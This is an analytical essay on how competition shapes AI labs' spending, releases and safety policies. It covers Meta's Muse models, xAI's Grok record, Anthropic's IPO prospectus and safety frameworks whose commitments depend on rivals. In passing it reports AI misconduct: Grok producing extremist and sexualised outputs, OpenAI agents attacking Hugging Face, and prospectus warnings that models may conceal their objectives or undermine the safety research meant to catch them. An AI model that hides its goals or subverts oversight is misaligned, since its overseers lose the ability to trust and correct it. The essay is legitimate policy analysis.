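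These sums are small next to the cost of Meta's data centres. Deitke's package comes to about $62.5 million a year, less than a thousandth of the $72 billion that Meta spent on buildings and equipment in 2025. If one researcher helped Meta get even 0.1 percent more out of that spending, the offer would pay for itself.

### From Llama to Muse

The new division released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. It scored 155.1 on the ECI, 22 points more than Maverick a year earlier. The best score among released models rose by about 13 points over the same period.

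Unlike the open-weight Llama models, Muse Spark is closed. Hindustan Times' *Meta unveils Muse media generation models, and signals shift to proprietary AI* reported in July that Meta was expected to eventually replace Llama with the Muse family. Closing a model helps with safety, because the company can monitor its use and correct its safeguards, whereas anyone can strip the safeguards from a downloaded copy. It also makes the model easier to sell. Zuckerberg had warned in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly, but the commercial motive alone would explain the change.

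Meta's later models improved quickly. In October, Meta released Muse Wonder, which Zuckerberg said "brings us to the frontier", according to NewsBricks' *Meta Launches Muse Wonder AI Models With Advanced Coding* (2026). Business Today's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Wonder* reports that the strongest version, Muse Wonder Full, came second on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 and level with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Meta charges up to $200 a month for it. Within about five weeks, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had released a total of four models with higher scores.

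On 9 November, the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, Meta released the much smaller Muse Ember. Mint's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model* (2026) reports that it scored 36 on the index, level with Claude Haiku 5.5. Meta says Muse Ember costs $0.14 per index task, compared with $2.39 for Muse Spark 1.3. Meta used Muse Wonder Full to help train it, so part of the return on an expensive model can come from the cheaper models it helps train.

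Meta calls Muse Wonder its most aligned model and reports a harmful-action rate of 0 percent on its tests of agents, according to SC Media's *Meta releases new AI models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full*. How reassuring this is depends on the number of trials, since no harmful actions in 100 trials would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 percent.

### Meta's delay

On 15 September 2026 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had "delayed shipping Muse for several months to focus on safety and security". ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026) carries the full post. He was almost certainly referring to the Muse assistant, an app launched in September that orders groceries and books travel. Some reports took him to mean a model, but Muse Spark had been out since April.

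This is the clearest case so far of a trailing company saying it delayed a release for safety. An assistant that spends people's money and reads their messages could do obvious harm, so a delay makes sense. But Zuckerberg didn't give the original launch date or say what the extra tests found, and he was arguing at the time that AI companies didn't need a coordinated slowdown. Meta had also postponed a model called Avocado because it performed worse than rivals' models, the New York Times reported in March.

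Zuckerberg argues that competition makes companies careful. He says that users won't want agents that ignore their wishes, and that companies face heavy liability if their models cause harm. The point about users is plausible for mistakes they notice, such as an assistant booking the wrong flight. It is much weaker when the person harmed isn't the user, or when the harm is rare and severe. Liability can cover some of those cases, but only if victims can prove who was responsible and the company can afford to pay.

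He also says that Meta has committed "the significant majority" of its computing power to serving people instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement. Meta can make this promise more easily than most companies because it has billions of users. Even a minority of its computing power could support a very large research programme.

### Colossus

xAI's main advantage was how fast it could build. It says it installed 100,000 Nvidia chips at its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days in 2024, and doubled the number in another 92. The local grid couldn't supply enough power at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines. By the spring of 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, had counted 35 of them at the site. The county approved a permit for 15 that July, after xAI had already been running turbines for months. xAI argued that temporary turbines didn't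 need one.

Colossus gave xAI far more computing power, but xAI's models didn't improve in proportion. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 3, which scored 139.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). DeepSeek-R1, released a month earlier, used a hundredth as much computation and scored slightly higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet used about a tenth as much and beat Grok 3 by nearly three points. The computation estimates are uncertain, but errors of a few tens of percent wouldn't change the comparison.

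xAI came much closer to the lead with Grok 4, which it released on 9 July 2025, within two years of the company's launch. Epoch AI scores the model 147.4, against 148.8 for OpenAI's o3-pro.

xAI then lost ground. In November 2025, Musk said that Grok 5 would arrive in the first quarter of 2026 and that he thought it would be the smartest AI in the world by a significant margin. In June, Omni's *Glömda frågan vid hajpen* reported that Grok 5 still hadn't appeared and that models from more than ten competitors were beating Grok 4.

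SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion, and later held the largest stock-market listing in history. xAI therefore no longer had to fund its data centres by itself. It released Grok 4.5, its first flagship model after the merger, on 8 July. Republic World's *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI Launches Grok 4.5 Ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Debut* notes that the model came out a day before GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had postponed because the US government wanted more testing. Cursor, a code-editor company that SpaceX had agreed to buy, worked with xAI during Grok 4.5's training.

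Grok 4.5 was cheap for its ability. It scored 54 on the Artificial Analysis index at $0.31 per task, while Claude Fable 5 scored 60 at $2.75 per task (Artificial Analysis, *Four frontier launches in eight days*, 2026). Grok 4.6 followed in August. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it behind only Claude Opus 5 on a test of agents doing office work and found it statistically indistinguishable from Fable 5.

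xAI has since released Grok 4.7, which passed 5 percent of attempts at the professional tax assignments in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*. That is about level with Muse Wonder at 6 percent and GPT-6 Astra at 4.8, and less than half of the 10.8 percent achieved by Claude Sonnet 5.5. xAI also sells computing capacity to Anthropic. In late November thezvi suggested that SpaceX "should probably give up and serve the compute".

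### Grok's safety record

xAI published no safety report when it released Grok 4. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called the company's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks of Anthropic called it reckless, though he acknowledged that his own company, OpenAI and Google also had problems with their release practices. Both worked for competitors, but their complaint was easy to check. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. xAI's model card for Grok 4 is dated 20 August, six weeks after the release.

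In May 2025 Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X, Musk's social network. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and promised to publish those instructions and monitor its answers around the clock. On 8 July, the day before Grok 4 launched, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed an update that had been live for 16 hours. The update included instructions for Grok to tell it like it is and not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

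Less than a week later, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, along with similar ones for Anthropic and Google. xAI's contract is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's view that companies with badly behaved models will fall behind, at least in the short run.

A larger failure followed around New Year 2026, when X users had Grok edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to make them appear undressed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

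Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The British regulator Ofcom and the European Commission opened formal investigations, and California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop. The company first limited image generation on X to paying users, then said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Reuters reporters could still get Grok to produce sexualised images in February.

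Competition explains only part of this record. Former employees told The Verge in February 2026 that xAI felt stuck trying to catch up, which fits that explanation. But one of them said that Musk wanted Grok to be more unhinged because he regarded safety as a kind of censorship. If so, he might have run xAI much the same way without any rivals. Still, a company that starts behind needs some way to stand out, and selling a less restricted chatbot was one of the few options open to xAI.

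### What the spending bought

The table shows how far each company's best model was behind the leading released model on the ECI. Epoch AI finds that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gaps can be roughly converted into months.

| Date | Leading model | Meta's gap | xAI's gap | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 144.0 | 11.3 points (10 months) | 5.3 points (5 months) | In 2025: Meta $72 billion, xAI at least $7.8 billion |
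| July 2025 | o3-pro, 148.8 | 16.1 points (14 months) | 1.3 points (1 month) | As above |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 157.7 | 2.6 points (2 months) | 10.3 points (9 months) | Planned for 2026: Meta $115–135 billion; xAI's is now part of SpaceX's |

The rows for 2025 come from an older edition of Epoch's data, so the scores differ slightly from those above. The smallest gaps are within the margin of error. The last figure for xAI is based on Grok 4 and excludes later updates, so it probably overstates the gap. By July 2026 xAI was ahead of Meta again on the Artificial Analysis index, with 54 points to 51.

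The spending figures are not directly comparable. Meta's covers all its buildings and equipment, including what it needs for advertising and social networks. xAI's is the cash it used up in the first nine months of 2025, according to Bloomberg, and includes spending on staff and software. Even so, xAI got within about a month of the lead while spending far less than Meta. Meta then gained about a year on the leaders in nine months, after replacing the people in charge as well as buying more chips. Money seems necessary for catching up, but it doesn't determine how quickly a company does so.

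### Do laggards cut safety most?

The dates of model cards don't support the claim:

| Model | Position on the ECI at release | Delay before the model or system card |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | First | 87 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | First | 22 days |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 1.3 points behind | 42 days |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 11.3 points behind | None |

Only the company furthest behind published its results on time, and OpenAI, which had just taken the lead, had the longest delay. A lead didn't guarantee that a company would publish on time, though four models are far too few to show that leaders are worse at it. A model card published on time can also describe poor testing.

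Grok's harmful outputs fit the claim better. None of the leaders had a public failure as large as Grok's in January 2026, when Grok 4 was about seven points behind OpenAI's best model. Meta was further behind in 2025, and that August Reuters revealed that the company's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passage. The leaders' worst failures, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, have been of a different kind and may partly reflect how capable their models are.

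Meta's delay is the best evidence that trailing companies don't always rush their releases. It held back its assistant while xAI, which was also behind, was releasing a new Grok roughly every month. Armstrong's model suggests why two trailing companies might behave differently. In that model, safety depends on how much a team minds losing as well as on how far behind it is. Meta would still have its advertising income if another company built the best model. Musk has spent years in conflict with OpenAI, in court and in the market, so he probably minds losing to it much more than Meta does.

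## Anthropic's share prospectus and the cost of staying in front

Unlike Meta, Anthropic has no advertising business to rely on and gets "substantially all" of its revenue from AI, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. That statement comes from Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Anthropic published the prospectus on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 and 10 November.

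Investors can sue over false or misleading statements in a prospectus, which makes it better evidence of what competition costs than a blog post or an interview. But the threat of lawsuits also encourages companies to list even unlikely dangers. Anthropic's list takes up 93 of 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The financial figures are much more informative than these warnings, because including a danger doesn't show that Anthropic thinks it is likely.

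### A loss that was mostly on paper

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, fourteen times as much as a year earlier. Its net loss was $80.7 billion, of which $72.4 billion came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026).

A convertible note is a loan that turns into shares. Suppose an investor lends $1 billion, to be repaid in shares that are worth $1 billion when the loan is made. If the company's value then triples, it owes shares worth $3 billion and records a $2 billion loss, although it hasn't paid anyone. Anthropic's loss was so large because the company's value had risen so much.

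Without these changes, the loss would have been about $8.4 billion. That figure still includes costs that Anthropic leaves out of its adjusted operating income, which was $1.6 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue rose to $17.0 billion in the third quarter, but that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026), a main cause was $5 billion of computing capacity on short-term contracts, which cost much more than long ones. Anthropic accepted the higher prices to get chips sooner.

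### The pressure to keep releasing

More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, TechCentral.ie reports. Two customers provided nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025, and many of the largest customers can leave easily because they have no long contract, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, which relies on Reuters' reading of an earlier draft of the prospectus. In that draft, Anthropic described continuous, overlapping releases as a normal part of being at the frontier.

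The 80 percent overstates what a delay would cost, because many customers who switched to a new Claude model would otherwise have kept paying for the old one. The third quarter is a better guide to that cost. Growth slowed from 145 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes partly to a run of unpopular Claude models and the favorable reception of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra only reached customers in September, so it can't explain much of the slowdown. Anthropic's quarterly revenue still grew by $5.4 billion.

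Anthropic still hurried to respond. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. Ten days later Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which Reuters described as an answer to Astra. Anthropic said the call applied to future models that could fully automate AI research. That position is coherent, but it doesn't limit how often Anthropic releases models before such systems exist.

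### What Anthropic has agreed to pay

The October prospectus left the total for computing commitments blank, so journalists added up the contracts themselves and got very different figures. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) explains that the journalists were counting different things.

| Total | Who gave it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $417 billion | TechCentral.ie, October | Firm commitments since late 2025; nearly double with cancellable or planned contracts |
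| $518 billion | Reuters, September | Expected spending over a decade, about 80 percent of it unavoidable |
| $807 billion | MarketWatch, October | Commitments and possible further spending |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic, 2 November | All purchase commitments and leases |
| $900.9 billion | Anthropic, 10 November | The same, updated |

The first two counts are closer than they seem, since 80 percent of $518 billion is $414 billion. Anthropic's own total replaces all the estimates, but it excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic may pay under arrangements without fixed amounts, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026).

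Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion over that year. But it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic could therefore hold back a model for several months without running out of money.

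The later payments are harder to meet. About half the total falls due by the end of 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). That leaves roughly $380 billion for the three and a quarter years after September 2027, or $117 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue would have to grow by about 70 percent to cover those payments alone.

The contracts don't oblige Anthropic to train new models quickly, because it could use the same chips to serve customers or study safety. But much of the money is due regardless of sales, so a long slowdown would cost Anthropic far more than it would have a few years ago.

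### Rivals as suppliers, owners and customers

Some of this money goes to Anthropic's competitors. Google owns part of Anthropic, resells Claude and will supply up to $114.5 billion of computing through 2033. Google's stake was worth more than $100 billion at the price Anthropic set for its shares. Amazon, which also develops AI models, likewise owns part of Anthropic, resells Claude and supplies computing.

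xAI is a more surprising supplier, given how poorly its own models have done against Claude. Anthropic has agreed to pay it up to $120.5 billion over terms extending into 2029. The payments will reach about $3.1 billion a month once xAI has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). That is nearly as much as Anthropic spent each month on all its computing in the third quarter. Three months of payments would come to more than the $7.8 billion that xAI used up in the first nine months of 2025.

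In Armstrong's model, Google's stake in Anthropic should make the race safer, because a company that owns part of its rival has less to lose if that rival wins. xAI, by contrast, earns rent as long as Anthropic keeps buying capacity, however careful Anthropic is.

Suppliers can also use their position against a customer. Anthropic gave Windsurf only a few days' notice when it cut off access to Claude. Anthropic warns that cloud companies might favour their own models in pricing or in access to computing power, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Either side could cancel Anthropic's original contract with SpaceX, xAI's owner, with 90 days' notice, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. If the later agreements have the same clause, Anthropic could have three months to replace a large part of its capacity.

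Anthropic's rivals are probably among its paying customers. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, and Mint suggests that these include other AI laboratories training their models on Claude's answers. That share of revenue for the first nine months would be $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. If Anthropic blocked these customers, it would lose those sales but would also stop helping competitors catch up.

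### What Anthropic tells investors about safety

Anthropic warns that its precautions "could slow our capability gains" relative to less constrained rivals, TechCentral.ie reports. Armstrong's model also assumes that precautions can slow a developer relative to less cautious rivals.

Anthropic doesn't offer to slow down alone. According to Mowshowitz, it will accept outside evaluators inside the company, but any further measure has to apply to the whole industry. He reads its core business plan as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and says Anthropic claims it would lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, investors should expect Anthropic to keep automating its research as long as its rivals do.

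The prospectus also describes the risks of that plan. A flaw in one model could pass into its successors and be "difficult to detect or remediate", as CBS News reports. Research could advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Claude already does some of Anthropic's safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to catch it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds that Anthropic expects its models' alignment may become harder to measure because they are getting better at concealing their objectives. Anthropic also told investors that it might soon reach its own threshold for accelerated research, so these warnings are more than legal precautions.

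The draft that Reuters saw described safety work as "resource-intensive" and its returns as unclear, but didn't say how much it cost. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that Anthropic had separately said about 6 percent of the computing power for its AI research went to safety in a sample week in July. One week is a small sample, and some safety work depends more on staff than on computing power.

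Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, people who bought shares based on the prospectus may be less prepared for an expensive delay than people who have followed Amodei's public statements.

### Who could protect a costly safety decision

If testers found that a finished model hides its objectives and would take six months to fix, the founders' wishes would mostly determine whether Anthropic's unusual legal structure helped.

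If the founders wanted to delay, outside shareholders could do little to stop them. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people it affects and with its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The board could therefore defend a delay even if it lowered the share price. The seven founders also control a single Class F share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and any four of them can decide how to cast those votes, according to Mint.

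If the founders wanted to release the model anyway, the public benefit duty would be much less useful. As at OpenAI, the directors decide how to balance profit against the public benefit, and under Delaware law only shareholders can sue over that decision. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a better safeguard because its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic and can elect and remove four of the seven directors. Those four could in principle order a delay or replace the chief executive.

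But Mowshowitz finds that the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety, and that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Many employees own large amounts of Anthropic stock, which gives them a financial reason to support a release, although some joined because of the company's concern for safety. The structure protects founders who want to be careful much better than it protects the public from founders who don't.

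The founders together own about 10 percent of Anthropic, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price. Each can sell or give away 98 percent of their shares before losing a say in the Class F vote, and they have made non-binding pledges to give away 80 percent. A founder who had given away that much would lose less money if there were a delay or if the company failed.

Lenders can demand payment from Anthropic without winning a vote, so no class of shares protects it from its bills. The company warns that slower growth could increase the risk of defaulting on financing agreements, NDTV Profit reports. Amodei has said he hopes to borrow in the debt markets, according to *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026).

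### OpenAI's unaudited figures

OpenAI hasn't published a prospectus. In October an unnamed source told Reuters that OpenAI had told investors that its annualised revenue was $50 billion and that it projected $70 billion by the end of 2026, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). These figures are unaudited, and OpenAI declined to comment.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue works out at $68 billion a year, but the comparison is rough because companies can annualise revenue in different ways. Anthropic multiplies its usage fees for the last 28 days by 13 and its monthly subscription fees by 12, and OpenAI may use a different method. US rules require audits of full-year accounts but not of interim ones, so Anthropic's 2026 figures are probably unaudited too.

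Reports of OpenAI's computing plans vary widely. In December 2025 it had commitments of $1.4 trillion and was forecasting an operating loss of $74 billion for 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* (2025). In February 2026 CNBC and Reuters reported that OpenAI had told investors it expected to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. Anthropic's commitments of about $450 billion through 2030 include only signed contracts, whereas OpenAI's $600 billion is its expected spending.

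### The listing

Anthropic set its share price at $83 on 18 November, above the range of $70 to $78 that it had announced eight days earlier. The sale raised $81.3 billion, the most in any stock-market listing. Business partners, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, put in another $26 billion. The total would cover about a year and a half of Anthropic's computing payments at the rate it owes over the next year.

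The shares opened the next day at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17 percent above the offer price. At that price Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion including shares promised to employees and others.

Investors seem to have cared less about the warnings about human extinction than about Anthropic's finances. Reuters reported the warnings in late September, but in early October prospective buyers still thought the company could be worth up to $2 trillion. They lowered their estimates to $1.4–1.5 trillion after Anthropic briefed them on its finances, The Paypers reports, and to about $1.2 trillion after technology shares fell on 5 November. Investors may have doubted the danger, or assumed that Anthropic would never give up much revenue to avoid it.

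Most existing shareholders can't sell all their shares for up to 180 days after the listing, and the founders must wait up to a year. Employees with savings tied up in the company therefore have a strong interest in its share price until at least spring 2027, when Anthropic may have to decide whether to release models that can do much more of its research.

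## Safety policies that depend on what rivals do

Anthropic's safety framework is meant to guide what the company does if it builds a model that can do much of the company's research. Since February 2026, that guidance has depended partly on what Anthropic's rivals do. OpenAI and Google have also made some of their precautions conditional on other developers' actions.

### How a safety framework works

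A framework has four parts, which one of the dangers in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) illustrates:

1. **Threshold.** The company describes a dangerous ability. Here it is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe.
2. **Test.** Staff and outside experts check how close a model is to the threshold.
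3. **Safeguard.** If the model is too close, the company must add protections. Anthropic uses filters that block dangerous requests, checks on customers who want fewer restrictions, and security against theft of the model.
4. **Decision.** Managers release the model, restrict it, delay it or stop developing it.

A company that can't release a model until it has built a safeguard has a strong reason to start building it early. Anthropic considers this "forcing function" a success of its first policy.

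AI companies write the safety rules they have to follow. In October 2024 Anthropic doubled the maximum time between full assessments from three months to six, because frequent testing had left its teams too little time to improve their methods. In May 2025 it decided that its security standard didn't have to protect against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic's stated reasons for both changes were technical and didn't involve competitors.

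The final decision also rests with the company. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but management decides, as The Decoder notes.

The table compares one version of each company's framework. The Google, Meta and xAI versions date from 2025, and a company can replace its framework at any time.

| Framework | Example of a threshold | Main response | How rivals matter |
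|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI doubles the pace of AI progress | Publish a risk report, with outside review if it is heavily redacted; delay in some cases | Promises to delay depend on rivals' progress and safeguards |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High": the model gives novices real help with known biological weapons | Safeguards before release; at "Critical", safeguards during development too | OpenAI may lower a requirement after a rival's unsafe release |
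| Google, September 2025 | The model gives serious help with high-impact cyberattacks | A review of the safety case before release | Google treats some protections as recommendations for the whole industry |
| Meta, February 2025 | The model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack | Stop development if Meta can't reduce the risk | Models already available can make a new one less "unique" |
| xAI, August 2025 | The model answers 1 in 20 restricted questions, or lies half the time in a test of honesty | Add safeguards until the model scores below these limits | The limits are fixed numbers |

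Meta's framework doesn't need a separate clause about competitors. If a rival has already released a model that makes an attack possible, Meta's equally capable model no longer "uniquely" enables it.

xAI's limits don't move with its rivals, but they are lenient. If a model answers 5 percent of dangerous questions at random, someone who tries 20 times has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one answer.

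A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets new laws in California and the European Union. It uses some different definitions of catastrophic risk, but OpenAI still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an essay on the April 2025 version, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" and that OpenAI hadn't worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI has since added safety reviews before internal use, which address part of that complaint.

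### What the clauses about rivals allow

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

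Fortune (2025) reports that critics objected to the clause at once. They included Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI. The conditions are fairly strict as written, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them, and it has to judge a competitor's safeguards without seeing that competitor's internal tests.

Anthropic started with a firmer commitment. In its 2023 policy, it promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) points out that this could have required Anthropic to pause while competitors carried on.

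From October 2024, that promise had an exception that let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. The February 2026 policy made this exception the general rule.

Anthropic now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It writes of the stricter industry measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix sets out what it does promise:

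| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All rivals at the same level have strong safeguards | Match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
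| A rival is level and has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

The last row isn't in the appendix. It covers the cases that the other three leave out, in which Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing. The promises in the first two rows apply only to models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research. The company has told investors it may soon meet that threshold.

Anthropic's position in December 2026 is probably closest to the last row. Its best public model is level with OpenAI's on Epoch's index, so Anthropic would struggle to produce the "clear evidence" of a lead that the first promise requires. The second promise requires "strong evidence" that every rival that has such a model, or will soon have one, is careful. A single secretive company could prevent Anthropic from getting that evidence.

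Anthropic has revised the policy several times since February without restoring the old promise. In April it added that it might pause even where the appendix didn't require it to. Later that month it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews. The July version narrowed the threshold for automated research. If AI greatly speeds up research but other causes slow it down, so that the overall pace of progress stays constant, Anthropic won't count the threshold as crossed. It argues that the trend would then probably continue rather than accelerate. That makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway progress, but a company could rely heavily on its models for research without triggering the rules.

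Anthropic's policy also includes a check on using rivals as an excuse. If the company decides that the danger from the industry's models is high, but goes ahead partly because its own model adds little to that danger, it must publish how it compared itself with competitors and what it did to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Trust must both approve the risk report, which the chief executive can otherwise approve without them.

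### Why a lone pause might make things worse

Anthropic describes a collective action problem in which, if one careful company stopped, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Few companies have said so plainly that competition changed their safety policy, so this is some of the strongest evidence in any of the cases. But Anthropic also writes that the situation "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because it expected pressure from careless rivals, before it had to pause.

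Competition may not have been the only reason. MarketNews' *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's announcement, adds that the thresholds were less clear than expected and that a company could hardly meet the highest security requirements alone. Anthropic would have faced these problems even with less competition, although a slower race would have given it more time to solve them.

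At the recent rate of progress on Epoch's index, a company that paused for six months would fall about seven points behind, slightly less than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Anthropic could still do most kinds of safety research with a model that far behind, though it would lose customers. A pause of two or three years would be much harder to survive, and Anthropic can't know in advance how long it would need to make a dangerous model safe.

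One objection is that if every policy yields to the others, none of them binds anyone. If two companies each promise to be careful as long as the other is, they keep their promises whether both are careful or both are careless. This is the stag hunt from the game-theoretic models. Conditional promises can help in such a game, but only if companies can show one another what they are doing.

Rivals can rely on an unconditional promise when deciding what to do, so Anthropic made the careful outcome harder to reach when it dropped most of its promise. The effect is smaller if nobody believed Anthropic would really have stopped. GovAI, a research institute that studies AI governance, concludes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse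 to weaken their own commitments.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the research group AI Now Institute, argues that Anthropic has focused on future catastrophes at the expense of present harm since its first safety policy, and is now dropping a "veneer of safety". If she is right about the first policy, the promise to pause protected the public less than it seemed to, because it never covered the everyday fraud and computer crime that people were already using Claude to commit.

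### How one release could loosen other companies' rules

In a hypothetical example, companies A, B and C sell equally capable models, and criminals make 1,000 attempts to get help with an attack. A and B each block 95 percent of attempts.

1. C releases a model that blocks only half. Criminals who can compare the models all use C's, and 500 attempts succeed.
2. B has a clause like OpenAI's. It lowers its own requirement to 60 percent and announces the change. B's model is still safer than C's, and the number of successful attempts is still 500, so B has met all its conditions.
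3. A has promised to match its rivals only while all of them have strong safeguards. Two of them no longer do, so A goes down to 70 percent.
4. C improves its model until it blocks 95 percent. The criminals switch to B's, and 400 attempts succeed.

If A and B had kept their old safeguards, only 50 attempts would have succeeded after C's improvement. Each company's change did no harm when it was made, but together the changes left the public much worse off. The four conditions OpenAI announced don't include restoring the old safeguards once a rival has improved.

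B's excuse also depends on how criminals behave. If they spread their attempts evenly among the three models, about 200 succeed after C's release and 317 after B loosens its rules. B would clearly add to the danger, and a company applying OpenAI's conditions honestly would have to keep its safeguards.

The excuse that a rival is careless is weakest for accidents, because the rival's carelessness doesn't reduce the danger from a company's own model. If two companies each run an independent 10 percent chance of losing control of a model, the chance that at least one of them does is 19 percent.

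Anthropic plans to keep its present protections against biological weapons whatever its rivals do, so the chain also wouldn't work in quite this way for them. The chain better fits Anthropic's rules for future models that automate research, because those promises are conditional.

### Does competition spread good practice?

Anthropic's founders have long claimed that competition can also improve safety. In October 2026, a campaigner for AI regulation asked why anyone should trust the company. Dario Amodei answered that its strategy had always been a "race to the top", according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026). The idea is that a responsible company at the frontier raises the standard its rivals have to meet.

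Safety frameworks are the best example of policies that depend on what rivals do. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google in May 2024. Anthropic says its policy encouraged the other two. The dates and the documents' similar structure are consistent with this, but governments were also asking for such policies, including Britain before its AI safety summit in November 2023.

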